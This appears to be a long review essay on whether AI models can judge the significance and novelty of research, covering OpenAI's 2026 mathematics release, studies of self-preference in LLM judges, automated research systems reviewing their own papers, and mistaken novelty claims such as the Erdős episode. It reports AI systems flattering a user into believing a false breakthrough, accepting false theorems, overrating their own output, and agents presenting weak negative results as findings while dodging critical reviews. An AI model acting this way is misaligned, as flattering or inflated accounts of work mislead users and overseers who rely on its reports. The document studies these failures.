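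*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended ones. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level.

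### Who chose the problems

People made the choices that most clearly required a sense of what matters. Erdős posed the unit-distance problem, and OpenAI's researchers gave it to the model as part of a collection of Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. For the October release, the company posed the 4,000 problems. Employees then picked the results they considered especially significant and grouped these into families, as CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* likewise describes the manuscripts as the results the company judged significant enough to publish.

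The model's task was to solve the problems it was given. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line of the prompt instructing the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. It is unclear whether a model helped staff draw up the list of problems or narrow down the results.

This staff selection also makes it hard to tell how often the model succeeded. Leech and colleagues treat 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, as its success rate. But if staff left out correct solutions that they found uninteresting, the model solved more than 372 problems. If it solved 800, for example, staff would have found more than half of its correct results uninteresting, and it would be useful to know whether the model could have predicted which ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments by mathematicians,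 Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed.

Wilton adds that mathematicians have given open problems their value over decades or even centuries. A system that solves such a problem has shown great mathematical skill, but it hasn't shown that it can recognise importance, because other people had already recognised the problem as important. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers of First Proof, gave Johnson the example of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on Earth. A system might be the first to work out the answer, but it would not change geology. To show that it can judge significance, a system would have to tell such questions from fruitful ones without being told by people which are which.

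This argument is sound, but it shows only that the release didn't test the model's judgement, not that the model lacks it. The model may have used some judgement. The prompt asked for full solutions, so when the model proved only a special case, it may have had to decide which special case was worth having. It also had to find intermediate results that would help, in proofs of up to 199 pages. However, the model can test whether an intermediate result helps a proof by trying the rest of the argument, and that test doesn't show whether the result matters to anyone else.

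Even within OpenAI, some researchers saw a weakness here. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, told Johnson in June that he works on a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". His comment came about four months before the October release, but the procedure behind that release gave the model no chance to show an agenda of its own.

### What specialists recognised

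The result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question all have a real part between 0 and 1, and under the Riemann hypothesis it is always 1/2. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. In its paper, OpenAI claims to prove that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

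Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ this is about 10²¹, while the full Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹². The new result is a long way from the hypothesis, but specialists immediately saw it as a major advance. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved it would receive "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). The number theorist Frank Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" in a digest of the release, and added that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. This paper had more human help than most, since it did not come from the standard procedure and people edited it for readability.

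Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the list included almost all the major open problems in group theory. Wilton named three solved problems that he cares a lot about and said there were at least ten others.

Most of these reactions came within days and mainly concern the questions, not the proofs. Wu was reading a list of solved problems, and Wilton had not yet looked at any of the papers in detail. A group theorist who hears that someone has settled the Boone–Higman conjecture immediately knows it matters, because group theorists have long wanted the answer. The experts' enthusiasm is good evidence that the results are significant if they are correct, but much weaker evidence about the model's judgement, since the problems were already famous.

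Roman Sauer's comment in the same collection is more revealing, because it concerns the ideas inside the proofs. A favourite technique of Sauer's is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies long-run behaviour. He recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended that work. Sauer found the technique and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thinks could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". People had chosen the two problems, but nobody seems to have told the model that this technique would help with both. Seeing what a method is good for is part of judging its significance, so the model may be better at judging significance than its assigned tasks suggest.

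Specialists can also agree on what a result says and still value it differently. The school method of multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and one of OpenAI's papers claims 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, this would cut the number of steps to about a third for tables with 10,000 rows. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's record-breaking long jump. But according to a summary of the results quoted by thezvi, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. A theorist can reasonably call the result historic while an engineer ignores it, and a single score for significance would hide that difference.

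### Results that nobody understands yet

The community view is most persuasive when a result is correct but nobody has understood it yet. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight into the bin. A paper like this can settle a question, but mathematicians can't yet get a method or an explanation from it.

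Lee also asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the results. It labelled at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Lee doesn't identify the result or say whether the model was right. Either OpenAI published a false claim about a famous problem, or one of its models wrongly rejected a real breakthrough. Lee expects the eventual test to be mathematicians' judgement of the results after proper examination.

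The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of mathematicians, had tried to prepare for this situation. It has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and operates from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI first approached some of the members about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members take no payment from OpenAI or any other AI company, and that nobody else takes part in their conversations.

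AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving more than 600 replies. The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use. If companies run such tests anyway, the group wants them to release significant results promptly and help pay for the work of understanding them. AGMAI also insists that this work remain "organic and community led", even when a company's model produced the results.

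Some of the group's requests would make it easier to judge novelty and significance. The group asks companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if a model found them independently. This is a reasonable precaution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how OpenAI staff announced solutions to ten Erdős problems in 2025, although those solutions were already in print. For a large release, the group also asks the company to explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its model failed to solve. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the results are typical or the best of a very large batch.

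OpenAI followed part of this advice a week later. It kept a public record of corrections, said roughly how many problems it had tried, and promised better citations and clearer writing. But by Leech and colleagues' count, only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs. However, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group itself said its involvement did not validate the results and called their publication a first step towards human understanding.

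A practical reason for requesting community control is that if a result becomes significant partly because people study it, whoever pays for workshops and conferences can influence which results become significant. OpenAI has said that it will fund events about the most important AI-produced results, but the advisory group wants existing non-profit institutions to decide which efforts to support. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* explains a related worry, raised earlier by the signatories of the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics. They fear that questions suited to AI methods will take priority as technology companies become more involved in research. A model trained on what mathematicians study under that influence could learn the companies' priorities along with the mathematicians'.

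### When models do the ranking

Some widely repeated claims about the importance of the October release come from AI systems. Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but note that the ranking, published by the site Proof Atlas, reflects the opinion of AI models. After the release, Will Depue asked GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank the discoveries of the past three years. According to thezvi, he found that 81% of the entries came from the release, while 59% of Fable 5.1's own top 100 did.

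Neither exercise compared the models' rankings with mathematicians' opinions, so neither shows that models rank problems well. The gap between 81% and 59% also suggests that the answer depends a good deal on which list is used. Specialists had hardly begun to read the papers, so the models had no considered judgement of the proofs to draw on.

Even if models and mathematicians agreed closely about famous problems, this would be weak evidence that the models judge independently. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, and a model that ranks it highly may only be repeating them. Sorting through its own output is harder for a model, because a statement it has just produced has no reputation yet.

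Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a human ranking of open mathematics problems that could be compared with rankings made by models. Working mathematicians proposed problems that people had seriously tried and failed to solve, and an editorial board assessed how notable each one was. The problems fall into several tiers, the lowest being "Moderately Interesting". Researchers could ask models to sort the problems without seeing the board's verdicts, ideally using recent problems that few people have discussed. No one seems to have published such a comparison. A good score would show only that a model agrees with a small board about problems that mathematicians had already thought worth submitting.

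### Slow and divided verdicts

Critics of the community view can reply that mathematicians are far too slow to judge everything that AI systems produce. Refereeing a long technical paper can take years, and The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) cites The Economist's view that verifying OpenAI's results will take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute has said only that the Navier–Stokes problem is "apparently" solved, and its rules require it to deliberate for a long time before awarding a prize. Slow verdicts are tolerable when a field produces a few major results a year, but if one model can produce hundreds in a few weeks, a person or an AI system will have to choose which to read first by predicting their significance.

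Mathematicians were also divided about the release. Lee quotes reactions ranging from "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history" to a comparison with a giant pile of excrement. The Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI and described the publication of more than 700 files at once as a display of power, not of scholarship. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao shared the group's statement.

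Much of this disagreement is about OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't show that mathematicians disagree about which theorems matter. Wilton is one of OpenAI's harshest critics in the Proofs and Prompts collection, but he lists more than a dozen of the company's results that he cares about. The experts who commented on the most famous problems were fairly close to unanimous.

Wu reports that even after the release, some people said the solved problems in their own fields were not so important after all. They may have had good reasons, since a problem that can be solved with three hours of computing may be less deep than it looked. But if mathematicians rate a problem as less important because a machine solved it, their judgments reflect their feelings about AI as well as the value of the mathematics, and a model trained on those judgments would learn both.

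Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, offers a better reason to value a solution less when it comes from AI. The Week reports that she sees problems as journeys during which mathematicians discover tools, connections and new questions, while AI models, she says, "just skip to the end". If much of a problem's value lies in these discoveries, a finished proof delivers only part of that value. The unit-distance disproof suggests that the rest can sometimes come later, since mathematicians studied the model's construction and used its ideas on other problems. However, it was one striking result that experts had time to study, not one of hundreds.

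It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Four other papers in the October release cite the new result on the zeta function. Another paper claims that no procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two other results from the release. So some of OpenAI's results already rely on others, before many people have understood any of them. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, so it is hard to tell whether the model or its operators made these connections.

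If AI systems go on to prove many more theorems this way, the early results will have changed what mathematics can do, even if people understand few of them. That would make the early results significant on a broad definition. The advisory group would probably disagree, because it regards human understanding as part of the purpose of mathematics. This dispute is about what mathematics is for, so better evidence about models' abilities would not resolve it.

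### Credit for asking the question

Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss research in the age of AI. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that the profession stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly where AI tools can supply the argument with little work. They also recommend that universities give credit for new questions and conjectures, new research directions and clear explanations. They count turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution in itself.

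These proposals would give more credit for the kind of judgement that OpenAI's model did not have to show in October, when people supplied the problems and chose which answers to publish. That arrangement depends on mathematicians continuing to share their questions. According to The Week, some researchers have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, to keep AI companies' bots from collecting them. The Harvard participants suggest that departments consider letting job applicants omit their future research plans. If more mathematicians keep their best questions private, AI companies will have fewer problems that people have already marked as important, and will rely more on their systems to find such problems.

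## Whether models misjudge their own work in particular

A system that looks for its own research problems also has to decide which of its answers are worth reporting. A model could do well on tests that use other people's papers and still judge its own work poorly, just as a good referee can miss the faults in her own paper.

Researchers worry most about self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good work by others. This bias is harmless when a model ranks only its own ideas and adds the same half a point to every score, because the order doesn't change. It does harm when the model compares its work with somebody else's, or decides whether its best result is good enough to show to a specialist.

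### Separating bias from quality

The obvious test is to count how often a model ranks its own answer above a competitor's. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time. The other judges also ranked Opus 5's answers first overall, so this figure mostly reflects the quality of its answers rather than bias.

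One way to correct for quality is to subtract it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgement that stands in for the answer's real quality. Ansari and colleagues had no gold judgements, so they compared judges with one another:

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that the model placed its own answer higher than the others did. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. The average bias was 1.22 places, out of a possible seven. The ranks in this table follow from the bias and from how often each model preferred its own answer:

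| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

A small part of the 1.22 comes from the method. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other models' answers down, which makes those models look more biased too. If every judge raised its own answers by the same amount, correcting for this effect would reduce the 1.22 to about 1.07 places.

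A positive number can also come from random ranking. A judge that ranked the answers at random would give each one an average rank of 4.5, so if its own answers deserved seventh place, it would raise them and look biased. This could explain the results for the two Qwen models. It can't explain the results for Opus 5, whose answers would fall under random ranking, or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges already placed near the middle. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so Sol may have been right about some of them and the other models wrong.

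A model that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one may favour its own text, or it may not know which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by repeating each comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of the model's own. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%, and other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 42%. Only the difference of 23 percentage points counts as self-preference.

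Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery and colleagues' well-known 2024 experiment on news summaries and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. Much of the early evidence for self-preference was therefore evidence that the models were poor judges in general.

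But some self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. The control accounted for nearly 99% of the effect on a set of maths problems, but about 68% on a test of truthfulness, where there was no simple right answer and other models supplied the reference verdicts. The significance of a research result is even harder to check than truthfulness, so the maths figure is probably a poor guide to how models judge their own discoveries. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024, whereas Ansari and colleagues found large effects in two of OpenAI's 2026 models.

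### Why a model might favour its own text

Models may favour their own work because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries also tended to prefer them. Another explanation is that models favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model chooses words to which it assigns a high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found that LLM judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did.

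The two explanations have different consequences for research. A model that favours text only because it recognises its own writing would still judge everyone else's results fairly. But if it favours any familiar text, it could also underrate unfamiliar ideas, including its own, and good new ideas are often unfamiliar. None of these experiments tested whether this happens with research results.

Telling the judges which model wrote each answer seems to have little effect on self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues did this on 200 of the medical questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. Recognition could still explain the bias, because the models may have recognised their own style without the names. In *UDA* (2025), showing real names reduced self-preference in larger models but increased it in smaller ones. Some models underrated their own answers, and bias ranged from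 −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so a developer would need to measure it for the particular model in use.

### Choosing among its own ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied a task closer to research than medical answers or news summaries. They had a model generate research ideas and then choose the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, and only about 200 per topic remained after a program removed near-duplicates. Claude then compared full versions of the ideas in pairs over five rounds. An idea gained a point for each win, and each round matched ideas with similar scores.

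Si and colleagues sent expert reviewers 49 of Claude's top ideas and 49 that other experts had written for the study. The reviewers did not know which were which, and a model had rewritten all of them in the same style. The reviewers gave Claude's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10, and the human ideas 4.84. Zhang and colleagues point out that this compares the best of thousands of attempts with a single idea from each person. Most of the human writers also came up with their idea on the spot.

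Claude appeared well qualified to choose. When Si and colleagues gave it pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, one accepted and one rejected, it identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. They then took the ideas that the reviewers had rated in the top and bottom quarters, and tested whether various judges could tell the two groups apart. Random guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | Agreement with reviewers |
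|---|---|
| Other human reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring single ideas | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, scoring single ideas | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| Reviewer from the AI Scientist, an automated research system | 43.3% |

The study included about 130 distinct ideas, so the two quarters together contained roughly 65. The gap between Claude's best result and the human reviewers' is therefore about two ideas, which is too small to show that people were better, and both results were close to chance.

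Claude's accuracy was 18 points lower on the new ideas than on the ICLR papers, but this doesn't show that it judged its own work especially badly. Humans wrote some of the new ideas, and the human reviewers' agreement fell by almost as much, from 71.9% on the ICLR papers to 56.1%. The two tests also differ in other ways. The simplest explanation is that an untried idea is much harder to judge than a finished paper, whoever wrote it.

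Si and colleagues have better evidence that Claude chose badly among its own ideas. Claude selected 49 of them, and one of the researchers also picked 49 by hand. Only 17 ideas were in both selections. Reviewers gave the human selection an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for Claude's. By the reviewers' standards, Claude had therefore written better ideas than the ones it selected. The comparison rests on one researcher's taste, but it suggests that Claude was limited more by its judgement than by its ability to generate ideas.

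### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

High scores for a proposal mean little if the idea fails in practice. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the earlier study, without revealing whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned ideas, and each wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

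These are the average scores out of 10 for the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas:

| | Human, proposal | Human, finished paper | AI, proposal | AI, finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

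Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed that it barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had not been compared with obvious rivals. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers with plans to recruit native speakers or other experts. The researchers instead used automatic tests to save time and money. This happened to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

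The fall in novelty scores is odd because the method in each idea stayed the same, and a disappointing experiment doesn't make a method any less different from earlier work. Similar methods published in the meantime probably don't explain the fall, since they should have lowered the human ideas' novelty score too, and that score hardly changed. Perhaps the reviewers' novelty scores partly reflected how promising an idea sounded, and the AI proposals sounded more promising than they were.

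This complicates any test of self-evaluation. If Claude had rated its own proposals highly, it would have agreed with the experts who read them, and both would have been too optimistic. A system trained on those experts' ratings would learn to write attractive proposals. The ideas in the study came from a 2024 model and were mostly about new ways of prompting language models, so the size of the drop may be different for newer models or other fields.

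### Systems that review their own papers

Some systems run experiments, write a paper about them and then review that paper. The best known is the AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and university collaborators. Its developers tested the first version's reviewer on 500 ICLR papers from 2022, and *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that it did about as well as human reviewers when accepted and rejected papers counted equally. The same reviewer scored 43.3% on the ideas in Si and colleagues' study, so doing well on conference papers did not make it useful for judging untested ideas.

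*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The system writes five reviews of each paper, and then a model acting as the conference's area chair reads them and decides whether to accept the paper. On ICLR papers from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of accepted papers that it accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected) was 66%. The human figure from the NeurIPS committees was also 66%.

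The two make very different mistakes, however. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while one NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of those that the other had rejected. But the automated reviewer missed fewer good papers (17%, against 52%). Suppose a research system writes 1,000 papers and 100 of them deserve acceptance. With the automated reviewer's error rates, it would approve 551 papers, of which only 15% would be good. With the human committee's rates, it would approve 201, of which 24% would be good. A lenient reviewer may suit a conference that mainly wants to avoid rejecting good papers, but it is a poor filter for a system that produces papers in bulk.

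Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop with its organisers' permission. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had already filtered the system's outputs at each stage. The team's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Similarly, their automated reviewer had generally rated papers the system wrote with recent models as close to borderline for a workshop. With only three papers, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have picked the successful paper.

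Independent researchers found no sign that an earlier version of the AI Scientist overrated its own papers. According to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the system's reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers that the system wrote for them. But the reviewer could not read figures or tables, and its reviews were well structured but too shallow for academic use. A reviewer that rejects every paper also doesn't help anyone find the rare good one.

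### Rejected by their own reviews

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested both the research and the self-review more rigorously. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 for their main research question. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. They had spent months thinking about the same question, and the agent couldn't have looked up their findings because they were not yet public.

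The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, and both scored 2 for significance. The authors complained more about the quality of the evidence. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented the negative results as real findings, even though the tests were too weak to show much.

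Kirgis and colleagues instructed the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, both from a separate copy of the agent and from outside tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the researchers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of designing better experiments. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

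In this case, the AI reviews were roughly right about the work, but the agents responded to them poorly. This was partly a failure of judgement, since an agent has to decide whether a criticism calls for another sentence or a new experiment. But it differs from self-preference, because an agent could submit a paper without overrating it, simply by carrying on despite the criticism.

Two projects are too few for a general conclusion. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not confined to Claude. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

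### When a chatbot calls joint work a breakthrough

In ordinary conversations, chatbots can be far more generous about work they have helped to produce. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described the best-documented case in The New York Times in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no advanced training in mathematics, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that the two of them had invented a new mathematical framework that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

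Brooks stopped believing the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. A model's assessment of a discovery can therefore depend heavily on whether the claim appears at the start of a conversation or after hundreds of pages of enthusiasm. In such a long conversation, the model is judging its own earlier statements but also responding to a person who hopes for good news, so self-preference alone can't explain the result.

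Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev later tested this kind of agreement in *BrokenMath* (2025). They altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false but plausible, and asked models to prove it. GPT-5, which did best, still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Models were more likely to do so when the conversation presented the false theorem as their own work. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

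An automated research system usually has no user to please, but its instructions often ask for a complete solution or a publishable paper, which may create a similar pressure to report success. A fresh copy of the model that sees only the result, not the work or expectations behind it, should be a more reliable judge.

### Second judges, hidden names and self-critique

Developers most often try to avoid self-preference by asking a different model to judge. This works best if the second model comes from another company, because models may also favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found a preference for the related model in nine of the 12 comparisons between different Qwen models. Ansari and colleagues found a family bias of 1.27 places in their medical tests, but this figure includes each model's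 preference for its own answers, so it doesn't show how much models favour other models in their family.

A panel of models from several companies reduces this risk, but agreement among them can be misleading. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude score 75 papers by automated research systems. It reports a correlation of 0.907 between Gemini's and Claude's scores and presents this as evidence that automated evaluation is reliable. But the systems varied widely in quality, and judges can agree on which systems are terrible without being able to identify a significant result. They may also make the same mistakes. The two models' scores correlated even more closely with a combined score, but this adds little evidence if the combined score draws on their reviews.

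A reviewer trained on human reviews may be a better choice than a general-purpose model. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used DeepReviewer, which it says matches human reviewers much more closely than the AI Scientist's own reviewer does. In the main comparison, DeepReviewer gave the Jr. AI Scientist papers an average rating of 5.75, higher than the papers from rival systems received. But the developers had selected those papers, and the average for everything the system had written was lower, so a fair outside assessment has to include the failures as well.

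Hiding the author's name is easy and prevents some obvious problems, but Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that it does almost nothing to reduce self-preference in recent models. Their judges were slightly more biased when names were hidden than when they were shown. Rewriting every idea in the same style removes more clues. After Si and colleagues did this, experts in a small test could tell AI ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. A model might still recognise the content or find it familiar. When Sternlicht and colleagues reduced ideas to short plans, their judges' verdicts followed much the same pattern as before.

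The simplest remedy is self-critique, in which the model looks for faults in its own work and revises it. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compared five ways of generating research plans. In one, a critic looked for clichés, gaps in logic and overlap with earlier work, and another agent revised the plan. Experts gave its plans an average novelty score of 2.17 out of 5, the lowest of the five methods, while the two best scored 4.17. The result is too uncertain to show that self-critique makes plans less novel, because only six experts took part, each rating five plans, and the methods used different models and tools. But it is consistent with the suspicion that criticism is better at refining an ordinary idea than at replacing it.

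A related remedy is to ask the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, including several Qwen models.

It is also hard to measure how much criticism improves a paper. *AppliedScientist* (2026) compares papers that a system revises after a fresh AI review with papers that it revises using only a fixed self-review prompt. In the first case, AI reviews both guide the revisions and score each new version. As with Scientific Thinker, rising scores may then show only that the system is tailoring its papers to the reviewer's scoring. The comparison with self-revision is a fairer test of the reviewer's feedback only if a different judge also scores the final papers.

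Kirgis and colleagues' agents suggest a stricter use of criticism, in which a review can stop a paper instead of only advising its author. This rule would have stopped both papers that the original authors rejected. But the agents' self-review never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

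## How far novelty judgements depend on access to the literature

Even a fair reviewer can't tell from a result alone whether it is new, because someone may have posted the same result last week.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 Pro improved on the paper it was given but not on the literature. In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck gave the model the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a standard method of finding the lowest point of a function in small steps. The paper proved that the method makes a certain kind of steady progress for steps of up to 1/L, where L limits how quickly the function's slope can change. GPT-5 Pro proved the same for steps of up to 1.5/L, and Bubeck confirmed that the proof was correct. But a second version of the paper, already posted online, had reached 1.75/L,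 the best possible value.

Some earlier work is unpublished. In the same collection, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reports that GPT-5 Pro predicted that briefly treating engineered immune cells with a drug that blocks sugar use would make them better at killing cancer cells. His laboratory had already confirmed this but had not published it, so no search could have found its result.

Earlier work can also be in print where nobody would think to look. Feng and colleagues mention Erdős problem 707, which Marshall Hall settled with an offhand example published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. A search for discussions of Erdős's question would not have led to Hall's example.

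### Ten "open" problems

The best-known case of mistaking a solution found in the literature for a new one happened in October 2025. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had given GPT-5 the problems listed as open in Thomas Bloom's database. Each prompt contained a link or screenshot and an instruction to search the internet for a solution even though the problem was listed as open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others.

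Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that this sounded as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself, and that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

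Weil's post treated the label "open" as meaning that a problem was unsolved. Bubeck and colleagues later explained that on the site it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has looked for a solution online and not found one. Such searches can easily miss an existing solution. One of the mathematicians had described problem 490 to fellow graduate students as a beautiful problem before learning that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify the problem.

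The solutions GPT-5 located show how earlier work can escape a search:

- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, with roughly 700 citations to sort through.
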